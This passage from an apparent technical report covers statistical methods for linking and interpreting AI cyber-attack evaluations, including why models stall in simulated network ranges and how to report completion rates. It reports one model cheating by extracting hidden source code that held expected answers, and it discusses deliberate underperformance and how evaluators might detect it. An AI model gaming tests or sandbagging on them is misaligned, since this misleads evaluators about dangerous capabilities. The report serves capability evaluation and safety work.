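If the anchors really are equally hard in both tests, the two columns differ only because the scales do. The *mean-sigma* method finds the straight line that gives the new difficulties the same mean and spread as the old ones:

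A = 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25

B = 0.2 − 1.25 × (−0.4) = 0.7

θ(old) = 1.25 × θ(new) + 0.7.

An AI model with an ability of 1 on the new scale has an ability of 1.95 on the old one. Subtracting 0.7 from 1.95 and dividing by 1.25 gives 1 again, so the conversion is symmetric. Slopes from the new test have to be divided by 1.25 to put them on the old scale, because one new unit equals 1.25 old units.

The stretch makes sense only if the units can differ, as they can in a two-parameter analysis. In a plain Rasch analysis, every slope is 1 on both tests, so the units should already match and the analyst should add only the difference between the means, 0.6. A ratio of 1.25 between the spreads would be either due to chance or a sign that the Rasch model doesn't fit.

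Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord published an alternative in 1983 that compares predictions instead of difficulties. At each of a range of abilities, the analyst calculates how many anchors an AI model should pass according to the old estimates, and how many according to the new estimates after conversion. The best A and B minimise

Σ [expected passes (old) − expected passes (new, converted)]²,

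where the sum runs over the chosen abilities. This gives less influence to milestones with very uncertain difficulties. A different prior can move the difficulty of a milestone that no run passed from 2.2 to 3.3, for example. That shifts the average difficulty of four anchors by almost 0.3, but changes the expected number of passes for an AI model of ability 0 by only about 0.06.

Neither method can correct for a bad anchor. Suppose someone publishes a solution to anchor 4, the new AI models learn it in training, and the anchor's estimated difficulty on the new test is −0.88 instead of 0.72. Mean-sigma would convert an ability of 1 on the new scale to 4.0 on the old one, about twice the correct figure. Stocking-Lord would give about 2.7 if all four anchors had a slope of 1 on the old scale. Both errors exaggerate progress, because the analyst attributes the new AI models' success on the leaked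 milestone to a difference between the scales and adds too much to compensate.

Dropping anchor 4 restores the correct answer, but the analyst first has to notice that its difficulty has shifted. Plotting the new difficulties against the old ones would show three points on a line and one far below it, though with real data the other three would be scattered too. Even if the analyst knew the abilities exactly, ten runs at an anchor with an even chance of success would give its difficulty a standard error of about 0.63. A shift of 1.6 between two such estimates is 1.8 standard errors of the difference. With 40 runs at the anchor on each test, the same shift would be 3.6 standard errors.

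*Joint calibration* avoids the conversion. The analyst puts both tests in one response matrix, leaves blanks where an AI model didn't attempt a milestone, and fits a single statistical model. Each anchor gets one difficulty and each AI model gets one ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index of this type, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a capability for every AI model and a difficulty for every benchmark.

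Joint calibration uses all the data at once, but it can hide a leaked anchor by giving it a difficulty between its old and new values. Adding new results can also change the scores of AI models that nobody has retested. Much of the standard software assumes that abilities follow a single bell curve, but Jiang and colleagues note that the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered. This seems especially likely when a matrix combines two generations of models. It's probably best to fit the tests separately first, check the anchors, and then run the joint calibration with a separate average ability for each generation.

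### Why anchors drift

The same milestone can be harder to reach in one network than in another. Finding a particular password takes more searching among 20 machines than among 4, and a run that gets to this step with little budget left has less chance of finding it. Checkpoint starts help because the evaluator can fix each run's starting budget and information, but the larger network still takes more searching.

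The supporting software is part of the surroundings too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in the Inspect evaluation framework and switched on a feature that prompts the model during the run. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24% on the same benchmark and didn't explain the difference. A gap this small wouldn't change any conclusions about GLM-5.2, but an error in an equating link affects every score converted with it.

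AI models make unreliable anchors for other reasons. Developers withdraw old models, and outside evaluators then can't run them on a new test. One name can also cover several versions. UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first tests, and that version was the first AI model to complete both The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower. An analyst who treated the two versions as one would mistake the improvement for a difference between tests.

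Open-weight AI models avoid both problems because an evaluator can keep a copy. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it could run exactly the same system again in five years. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so they can't anchor the top of a scale. They would probably score zero on a range like Zero Energy, which even GPT-5.6 Sol never solved in UK AISI's tests.

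### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Two versions of a test are hard to compare without a link, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100.0% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws in the same engine, V8, that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. OpenAI built the new version because it was concerned about contamination. However, the percentages on the two versions measure different things, so Astra's 61-point drop cannot be read as the share of its score that came from memory.

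| | Original ExploitBench | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 older flaws | 20 high-severity flaws from after Astra's knowledge cutoff |
| Target | The V8 engine | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| Credit | 16 flags, or full marks for code execution | Apparently code execution only |
| Attempts on each flaw | Five, merged into one result | Apparently averaged |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
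| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains in detail how the original set was scored. For the rebuilt set, OpenAI refers to code-execution rates, and the numbers fit that description. One flag on every flaw would earn 6.25% under the original rules, so Sol's 5.5% almost certainly excludes partial credit. Astra's 39.0% must be an average over several attempts rather than a count of flaws exploited at least once, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8.

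This difference in counting could account for much of the gap. If every attempt independently had a 39% chance of success, Astra would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of flaws. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so merging would probably help less. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution under the test's rules. If 5 of the 20 didn't allow it, Astra's success rate on the other 15 would be 52%.

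There is still good evidence that memory played some part. In one of the original tasks, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different public flaw, and used that one to achieve code execution. ExploitBench gives full marks for this. OpenAI itself thinks contamination may have inflated the results, but one example isn't enough to tell by how much.

The published scores aren't enough to link the two versions. The versions have no flaws in common, and Astra's perfect score on the original doesn't give a finite estimate of its ability. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so reducing its effort didn't bring its score into a measurable range. Only Sol has a usable score on both versions, and one model's scores can determine the offset between two scales but not the ratio of their units.

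Sol's score is also unstable. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's lead over Sol on the new flaws is roughly 2.4 log-odds units using the first figure and 1.6 using the second.

To get a usable link between the two versions, evaluators would need to run several older AI models on the new flaws and score both versions by whether each attempt achieves code execution. Reusing some of the original flaws in the new test wouldn't help much, because they may have leaked. Good anchor items have to stay secret, but evaluators have to use them repeatedly, and each use could expose them.

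### CAISI's aggregate scale

CAISI links benchmarks by joint calibration. It fits a Rasch model to the results of many AI models on several benchmarks, with a separate analysis for cybersecurity. The cyber analysis for GLM-5.2 covers ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. It also keeps results from two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which help connect AI models that were never run on the same tests.

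CAISI then converts abilities into points, with 400 points for each tenfold change in the odds of success. A tenfold change is about 2.3 units of θ, so one unit (a *logit*) is about 174 points. In a May 2026 analysis of five domains, including cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% interval of ±28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of success on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

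Kimi K3 has a wider interval on the cyber scale than the other AI models because UK AISI and CAISI placed it using ExploitBench alone. The others had results on more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. The wider interval rightly reflects the smaller number of tasks, but it may not account for any tendency of ExploitBench to favour some AI models over others. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models suggest that ExploitBench does favour some models.

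| AI model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by less than 3 percentage points on ExploitBench and by 22 points on CTF-Archive. A rough log-odds conversion puts those leads at about 20 and 160 points on CAISI's scale, so placing GPT-5.5 from one benchmark instead of the other would change its lead by about 140 points. Kimi K3's position could be wrong by a similar amount in either direction, and only results on other kinds of task would reveal the error.

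The scale also depends on some debatable choices. The Rasch model gives every task the same slope, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found large differences in slope within every benchmark they studied. CAISI chose the model for its simplicity and because it predicted results well. In the May analysis, CAISI gave equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain, so adding or removing a benchmark changes what the score means. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 doesn't explain how ExploitBench's 16 related flags enter a model built for independent passes and failures. Treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

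CAISI's scale is a good summary of how AI models compare across a stated set of benchmarks. It can't convert step 17 of The Last Ones into points, because the cyber analysis includes no ranges.

### Human hours

An evaluator can also measure difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on AI models, which removes the need for anchors. UK AISI assigns each task in its narrow cyber suite the time a human expert would take, then estimates the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

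In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months among the leading AI models, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies the length by almost 6 in a year. The later estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

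Those two AI models also reached the limit of what the suite can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the model could solve at least 61% of such tasks, which is below the 80% standard. The suite has no harder tasks to show where the model's success rate would start to fall.

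The times are uncertain. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. Also, tasks that take people a long time aren't always hard for AI models. Human hours are therefore most useful for explaining a result to people outside the field, and less reliable for deciding whether a milestone in one network is harder than one in another.

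Extending the time scale to whole ranges raises the problem of token budgets again. UK AISI left its ranges out of the time estimates because it had only two. The Last Ones, at an estimated 20 hours, would be well beyond the 12-hour limit, and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts. But those attempts had up to 40 times as many tokens as the narrow tasks, so adding them to the same trend would mix the effects of task length and token budget.

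### Rated demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) measures difficulty by what a task requires. It introduces 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields, and understanding what other people believe. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A language model rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on all 18 rubrics.

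An AI model's results on the rated questions determine its ability score on each scale. In the paper's example, an AI model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. The ratings don't depend on which AI models have attempted the task, so new AI models can't shift the scale. Zhou and colleagues argue that estimates from item response theory, by contrast, depend strongly on the AI models and benchmarks in the sample. The Rasch model avoids that dependence in theory, but only where it fits the data.

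In tests on 15 language models, predictions based on the rated demands were more accurate than those from standard machine-learning methods, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is encouraging for linking, since a new scenario is also a new task. A builder could rate every milestone in two networks and compare the ratings before any AI model had attempted either.

One of the rubrics seems particularly useful for attack chains because it rates *volume*, the extra difficulty that comes from packing many pieces of work into one task. An AI model that passes each step 98% of the time has only a 52% chance of completing 32 steps in a row, even though no single step is hard for it. A separate rating for volume would help distinguish a long chain of easy steps from a short chain with one very hard step. If difficulty is measured by human time, ten hours of routine work and ten hours on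 one difficult problem count the same.

The method has not yet been shown to work on attacks. The rubrics were written for questions put to language models, and may miss demands that matter in a network, such as recovering from a mistake made hours earlier. Language models also differ in how severely they judge text, so the same model should rate both scenarios. The top category on Zhou and colleagues' scales contains everything rated 5 or above, even though they describe the scales as having no upper limit. If most milestones in a hard range fell into that category, the ratings would no longer separate them.

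An evaluator could compare the two yardsticks by collecting expert times and demand ratings for the milestones of several networks, then running AI models from a checkpoint at each milestone with the same budget. The evaluator would fit each yardstick to some of the networks and choose the one that more accurately predicted pass rates in the others.

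## Finding out why a model stalled

If ten runs all stop after step 16 of a simulated attack, their rows in the response matrix are identical, whatever stopped them. The AI model may lack the skill for step 17, but it may also have run out of tokens, given up, refused to continue or hit a server error. Estimating ability from those rows means counting all of these causes as a lack of skill, so a developer could conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

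### Seven explanations for the same stall

Each explanation predicts something that the evaluator can look for.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The AI model lacks the ability | It keeps failing the step with more budget, better tools and a checkpoint start, and in other scenarios too |
| It ran out of budget | Its runs hit the limit while still making progress, and get further with a higher limit |
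| It chose to stop | Its runs end with budget left, and some make progress when prompted to continue |
| The elicitation was weak | The same model passes the step with different prompts, tools or memory |
| It refused or deliberately underperformed | A version without safeguards passes the step, or the result is far below what the model has done elsewhere |
| The environment was faulty | A known solution fails at the same point |
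| The obstacle has little to do with what the scenario tests | The model passes the relevant milestones when a checkpoint start takes it past the obstacle |

Several explanations can apply to the same stall, since a model may give up because the step is hard for it. Missing ability is the only explanation that an evaluator has to establish mainly by ruling out the others.

### Stuck before the part that matters

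UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it when the institute first tested the model, in April 2026. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so UK AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 later stopped in the IT part too.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI. The model can therefore pass the IT steps, but the completion rate doesn't show how good it is at the industrial steps. If all ten runs reached those steps, it passed them 30% of the time. If only three runs reached them, it passed every time, but with so few runs, we could say with 95% confidence only that its true pass rate is at least 37%.

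Starting the model ten times from a checkpoint at the first industrial step could show why it stalled. The same test would have been just as useful for the earlier version, which never got far enough for its ability at that step to be measured.

Starting the model from a checkpoint also gives it a fresh budget and a short history, and either alone could help it. A second set of runs, starting just before the obstacle, shows how much they matter.

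| Started just before the obstacle | Started just after it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the obstacle | Continues | The budget, or trouble keeping track of earlier work |
| Fails | Continues | A single obstacle |
| Fails | Fails | A broader lack of ability, weak elicitation or a fault that affects the whole environment |
| Passes the obstacle | Fails | Budget or history at first, then a separate obstacle |

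The pattern in the second row should worry a safety team because a person who could supply the one missing step, perhaps with a stolen password, might get the rest of the attack from the model.

### Stopping with budget to spare

Average progress that is still rising at the token limit is a sign that the budget ran out. UK AISI saw this when it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens, and it expected a larger budget to help.

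A larger budget makes no difference if the model stops before using it up. Kang and colleagues gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns per run on ExploitBench instead of the usual 300. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, for example to say that it can't get any further. More than 90% of each model's runs ended that way, with turns left. An evaluator who doubled the turn limit would have seen almost no change, and might have concluded that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

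The researchers then prompted the models to carry on after they stopped, and had them summarise their work when the history grew too long. In a third condition, they improved how the models managed that history. The table shows the results on 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, with or without coaching. Coverage is the share of the 16 flags that a model earned in at least one of three runs.

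| Condition | DeepSeek coverage | MiMo coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends when the model stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Model continues after stopping | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Model continues, with better context management | 51.8% | 67.0% |

Under the original rule, neither model achieved code execution, the most serious capability tested, on any of the 21 flaws. In the third condition, DeepSeek achieved it on two and MiMo on five, so the early stalls had hidden this ability in both models.

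The gains shrank as the runs went on. When DeepSeek continued after stopping, it averaged 1.57 new flags per run between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. At that rate, the remaining 1,400 turns would add about half a flag. MiMo's gains also tapered off, yet better context management raised its coverage by another 14 percentage points within the same 2,000 turns. A flat curve can therefore reflect how the evaluator ran the model as well as the model's ability. DeepSeek gained less than 3 points from the same change, so an evaluator can't assume that better context management will raise a plateau.

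Difficulty still mattered. Continuing added 2.4 flags per run for DeepSeek on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited, and half as many on the other 20. One would expect this if stopping early hid some of DeepSeek's ability and the harder flaws were also closer to its real limit.

The models' own explanations for stopping are informative but unreliable. The models sometimes wrote that a capability was impossible. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of such cases, and MiMo in 13.7%. In comparable runs without such a statement, the rates were 21.8% and 28.7%, although those runs had their whole length in which to succeed. Kang and colleagues caution that difficult tasks may cause both the pessimism and the failures. A stall that the model explains as "impossible" still needs the same checks as any other.

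### Coaching, tools and memory

Lee and Brumley tested whether prompts during a run changed the ExploitBench results. The test software prompted a model to submit its work if it hadn't done so for 50 turns, to consolidate when it had used three-quarters of its budget, and to continue if it stopped early. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each of four of the models reached Tier 3, where a program controls memory inside the sandbox.

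| AI model | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.5's gain is about twice its standard error if the two sets of runs are independent, but it is also the largest gain among nine models, so luck may have contributed. GPT-5.5 didn't improve on the harder tiers, getting outside the sandbox on two flaws without coaching and one with it. With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but achieved code execution on 16 instead of 18.

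Gemini did worse at hacking when coached, but runs cut short by connection failures probably explain much of the fall. These failures were about three times as common in the coached condition. Gemini also reached the flawed code on only 29 flaws, down from 40, even though that milestone mostly requires reading the patch. Without a record of why each run ended, an analyst would count the lost runs as evidence about the model.

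The rest of the software matters too. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, it reached Tier 3 on 20 flaws and achieved code execution on one, at about a fifth of the cost per run. Some models can't use the software. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) left GPT-4o-mini out of some comparisons in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* because the model failed to write its commands in the required format and made little progress. A zero score in those settings would have revealed very little about the model's knowledge of networks.

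A stall shared by many models can be misleading, as an example from outside cybersecurity shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first of six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six after OpenAI changed two settings. The standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead. Across the benchmark, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

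Agreement between models is strong evidence that a step is hard only if the evaluator has also varied the set-up. Every leading model on the leaderboard stalled before the second level, but they all used the same software, so the stall may have come from the software and not because the level was exceptionally hard.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With safeguards on, Astra could therefore stall earlier than Sol in an attack test, even though Astra is the more capable model.

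The most direct check is to run the same model with and without its safeguards. Before release, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. If a railfree version passes a step that the released version doesn't, refusal is the likely cause. If neither passes, refusal is less likely, though removing the safeguards may not remove all of a model's reluctance. Searching the transcripts for refusals takes less work, and in their audit Lee and Brumley did this for the standard phrases, but it would miss a model that keeps working without really trying.

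METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks the evaluator's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If a new prompt gets a model past a stall, the evaluator therefore needs to read the transcript to make sure the model didn't exploit a bug in the test.

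Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a model that intends to fail may keep failing even with better tools and a larger budget. Person-fit statistics can't help with a single run of a strict chain. The evaluator can compare the stalled step with the model's results on separate tasks that need the same skill, or change what the prompt implies about the purpose of the test. The evaluator can also train the model briefly on successful examples, since a model that already has the skill should need very few to recover it. None of these checks can prove that a model tried its best.

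### The unintended foothold in Zero Energy

Environment faults can help models as well as hold them back. UK AISI built Zero Energy without a planted route, but a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though they still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's view that the models effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold.

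GPT-6 Astra then solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which UK AISI reported as incomplete. Counting that run as a failure would have lowered the model's success rate from 100% to 92% because of a technical problem. Both models started inside the network, so these results don't show whether they could have broken in from outside.

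GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The other two models succeeded, so if Sol faced the same set-up, an unsolvable environment probably doesn't explain its failures. Sol is also less likely than usual to have refused, because UK AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. If Sol had the same accidental foothold, it must have stalled after the point of entry.

The remaining explanations for Sol's stall are its ability, its budget, its elicitation and a decision to stop. UK AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The budget is a serious possibility because even the successful models needed a long time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A somewhat slower model could run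 out of time on an approach that would eventually have worked.

The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. In effect, UK AISI will make the accidental checkpoint start deliberate, which will let it measure how well models break in separately from how well they move around afterwards.

### What transcripts can settle

The obvious way to find out why a model stalled is to read its transcript, but readers can disagree about what the transcript shows. Lohrasbi and colleagues studied attacks on a simulated corporate network, selecting the run with the most progress for each combination of AI model, scenario and working method. They asked five language models to read the complete records of these runs and choose the main cause of each bottleneck from seven categories, including planning, execution, recovery from errors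 and the environment. For one of the models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the diagnosis changed with the working method in the same scenario.

| Who divided the attack into subtasks | Most common diagnosis | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert | Failure to recover and adapt | 4 of 5 |
| The AI model, from a stated objective | Incorrect execution | 4 of 5 |
| The AI model, after exploring the network itself | Poor planning | 3 of 5 |

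This could mean the model's main weakness depends on how much planning it has to do. It could also be an accident of which runs the researchers selected, as they chose only one per row. Lohrasbi and colleagues treat agreement among the judges as a sign of consistency, and don't claim it shows a diagnosis is correct.

They also tried to find where a model struggled without relying on interpretation. For each subtask, they calculated how many standard deviations the model was above the average of the tested models in tokens, time and number of attempts, and added up the excesses. This can reveal a subtask that a model eventually passed, but only with unusual effort. However, a subtask that takes every model the same effort gets a score of zero, so the method can miss obstacles that stop every model.

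The mistake behind a stall may also lie earlier in the record. In this system, the same AI model carried out the attack and judged whether each subtask had succeeded. An outside judge rated how cautious the model's explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 when the model had declared failure and only 0.70 when it had declared success. If an agent wrongly judges that it has obtained some access, it will move on and fail at the next subtask, even if that subtask is easy. The last milestone the agent judged as passed is therefore worth checking.

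Transcripts seem most useful for deciding which experiment to run next. If a run repeats the same command until its tokens run out, a larger token budget is unlikely to help, but changing how the agent handles errors might.

### Testing the explanations

Replaying a known solution is the easiest test to run because it needs no AI model, and it should come first because the other tests are pointless if it fails. The evaluator should replay the solution on a clean copy of the scenario and on a copy of the state in which the stalled run ended. If it works only on the clean copy, the agent probably broke something during the attack. In a range with no planted route, an earlier successful run can serve as the known solution.

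Next, the evaluator checks how the runs ended. Those that hit the budget limit need a larger budget, and those that stopped voluntarily need a prompt to continue. A small improvement after these changes could easily be luck. A model with a 10% chance of passing a step will fail all ten of its first runs 35% of the time, so going from no successes to one means little. Going from none to five would be much better evidence. If the larger budget had made no difference, all five successes would fall in the second set of ten less than 2% of the time.

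Varying the elicitation is more open-ended, since there is always another prompt to try. A reasonable minimum is to test the model with the evaluator's standard software, with the developer's own agent program, and in a version without safeguards. Trying more set-ups creates more chances for a lucky success. If each of five set-ups has a 10% chance of passing the step by luck, at least one will do so 41% of the time. The evaluator should therefore rerun the best set-up before crediting the model with the step.

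Starting the model from checkpoints before and after the stall shows whether the problem is confined to one step. These runs come after the budget and elicitation tests because the checkpoints take more work to build.

Finally, the evaluator can put the same milestone in other scenarios to see whether it is still difficult. Outside researchers may find this step the hardest. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, note that few open and reproducible ranges with multiple machines are available, and that most public benchmarks test isolated skills.

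### Splitting the variance

If the same milestones appear in several scenarios, every AI model can attempt every milestone in every scenario, which is called a *crossed design*. The analyst can then divide the variation in pass rates among the models, the milestones, the scenarios and their interactions. An interaction is variation that the separate averages can't explain, such as a model doing unexpectedly badly on one milestone.

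In this invented example, models A and B each attempt two milestones in an office network and a factory network, starting from checkpoints. The example shows two sets of factory results side by side.

| AI model and milestone | Office | Factory, case 1 | Factory, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A obtains credentials | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| A reaches a second subnet | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| B obtains credentials | 70% | 60% | 60% |
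| B reaches a second subnet | 30% | 20% | 60% |

In both cases, an evaluator who tested only the office network would see B reach the second subnet just 30% of the time. B shows the same weakness in the factory in case 1 but not in case 2.

In case 1, the average of all eight pass rates is 60%. Model A averages 75% and B averages 45%, so each is 15 points from the overall average, and the difference between models contributes 15² = 225 to the variance. The two milestones average 70% and 50%, which contributes 10² = 100, and the two scenarios average 65% and 55%, which contributes 5² = 25.

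Based on these averages, we would expect B to reach the second subnet 60 − 15 − 10 = 35% of the time, but it does so 25% of the time across the two networks. This 10-point shortfall is the interaction between model and milestone, which contributes another 100 to the variance. The four contributions add up to 450, the variance of the eight pass rates.

| Source of variation | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
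| AI model | 225 (50%) | 100 (44%) |
| Milestone | 100 (22%) | 25 (11%) |
| Scenario | 25 (6%) | 0 |
| Model × milestone | 100 (22%) | 25 (11%) |
| Model × scenario | 0 | 25 (11%) |
| Milestone × scenario | 0 | 25 (11%) |
| Model × milestone × scenario | 0 | 25 (11%) |
| Total | 450 | 225 |

Interactions that involve the scenario account for none of the variance in case 1 and a third of it in case 2. In case 1, B probably lacks a skill and would likely stall at the same milestone in another network. In case 2, the evaluator should look for something peculiar to the office network before concluding that B lacks a skill. If both models had failed a milestone in the office and passed it in the factory, the interaction between milestone and scenario would have been large, and a faulty server would have been one of the first things to check.

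Real pass rates include luck, which adds to every row of the table. With ten runs for each of the eight combinations, luck would contribute about 25 to each source of variation, as much as any of the interactions in case 2. The analyst can estimate this amount from the variation between repeated runs and subtract it, but small effects would still be hard to detect. Forty runs per combination, or 320 in total, would reduce luck's contribution to about 6.

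Existing ranges don't allow this analysis. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower don't share any steps, so a difference between a step in one and a step in the other could come from the steps themselves or from the networks around them.

Irregular has published results that suggest an interaction between model and skill. On separate, smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94%. In evasion, which means avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Astra's extra ability may not extend to evasion, or roughly half of the evasion tasks may be impossible to solve, which would also keep two capable models near 50%. Nothing suggests that Irregular's tasks are faulty, but replaying a known solution for each one would show whether they can all be solved.

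### Real limits or lower bounds?

Lee and Brumley argue that the stalls on ExploitBench marked real limits in the models' reasoning. Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in the same environment with the same 300 turns, so the benchmark was solvable. The other models' runs also stalled with widely varying amounts of budget left. If turns had been the problem, most of the stalled runs should have used them all.

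Leftover turns are evidence against an exhausted budget, but they are also what one would expect if models were choosing to stop. Kang and colleagues found that most runs on the same benchmark ended with the model choosing to stop, and that continuing those runs led to more progress. They tested newer models than Lee and Brumley did, so their results don't prove that the original stalls had the same cause. They do show that a run can end with plenty of turns left and well short of what the model can achieve.

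Lee and Brumley also write that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, and see this as a sign of a limit in reasoning. Their own figures show a much smaller increase. Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to first reach Tier 5, 139 to reach Tier 3 and 206 to reach Tier 2, counting only the runs that reached each tier. Even if each step did take ten times as many turns, that would suggest the budget was too small.

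UK AISI takes the opposite view, describing its results on Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling". There is a good logical case for reading every score this way, because a success proves that a model can do something, while a failure proves only that it didn't do it under those conditions. But a developer's "inability" argument relies on failures, and no evaluation could support that argument if failures never counted as evidence of a limit.

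A stall is best treated at first as a lower bound on the model's capability, and as stronger evidence of a limit each time a serious attempt to get past it fails. Even then, the evidence covers only the budgets, tools and prompts that the evaluator tried. A developer that claims its model is incapable of a task should therefore have to show what it tried. MiMo would have looked incapable of code execution on all 21 flaws if Kang and colleagues had accepted its first stopping point.

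## Reporting a model's position and what it says about risk

When the harm comes at the end of an attack, how often an AI model finishes is the important number, and the average number of steps completed is a poor substitute. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the last of which is taking over a network. One model stops after step 24 in every run, while another finishes half its runs and stops after step 8 in the rest. The second model has the lower average, 20 steps compared with 24, but it takes over the network half the time and the first never does.

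The average number of steps a model completes sets only loose limits on its completion rate. A model that averages 17 of 32 steps could finish anywhere from 0 to 53% of its runs, and one that averages 28.5 could finish anywhere from 0 to 89%. Some harm can occur before the final step, for instance if an attacker steals data halfway through. In that case, the evaluator should report how often runs reach that milestone.

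### Results on The Last Ones

The table shows published results for The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The April figures come from UK AISI, the May figures from a later UK AISI post, and the July figures from UK AISI and CAISI. The last two columns are calculated from the published numbers.

| Published (2026) | AI model | Average steps | Runs finished | 95% interval for completion rate | Average steps in unfinished runs |
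|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 |
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 17.7 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Unknown |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Unknown |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 15.3 |
| July | Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 26–88% and 35–93% | About 22, if the average covers those two |

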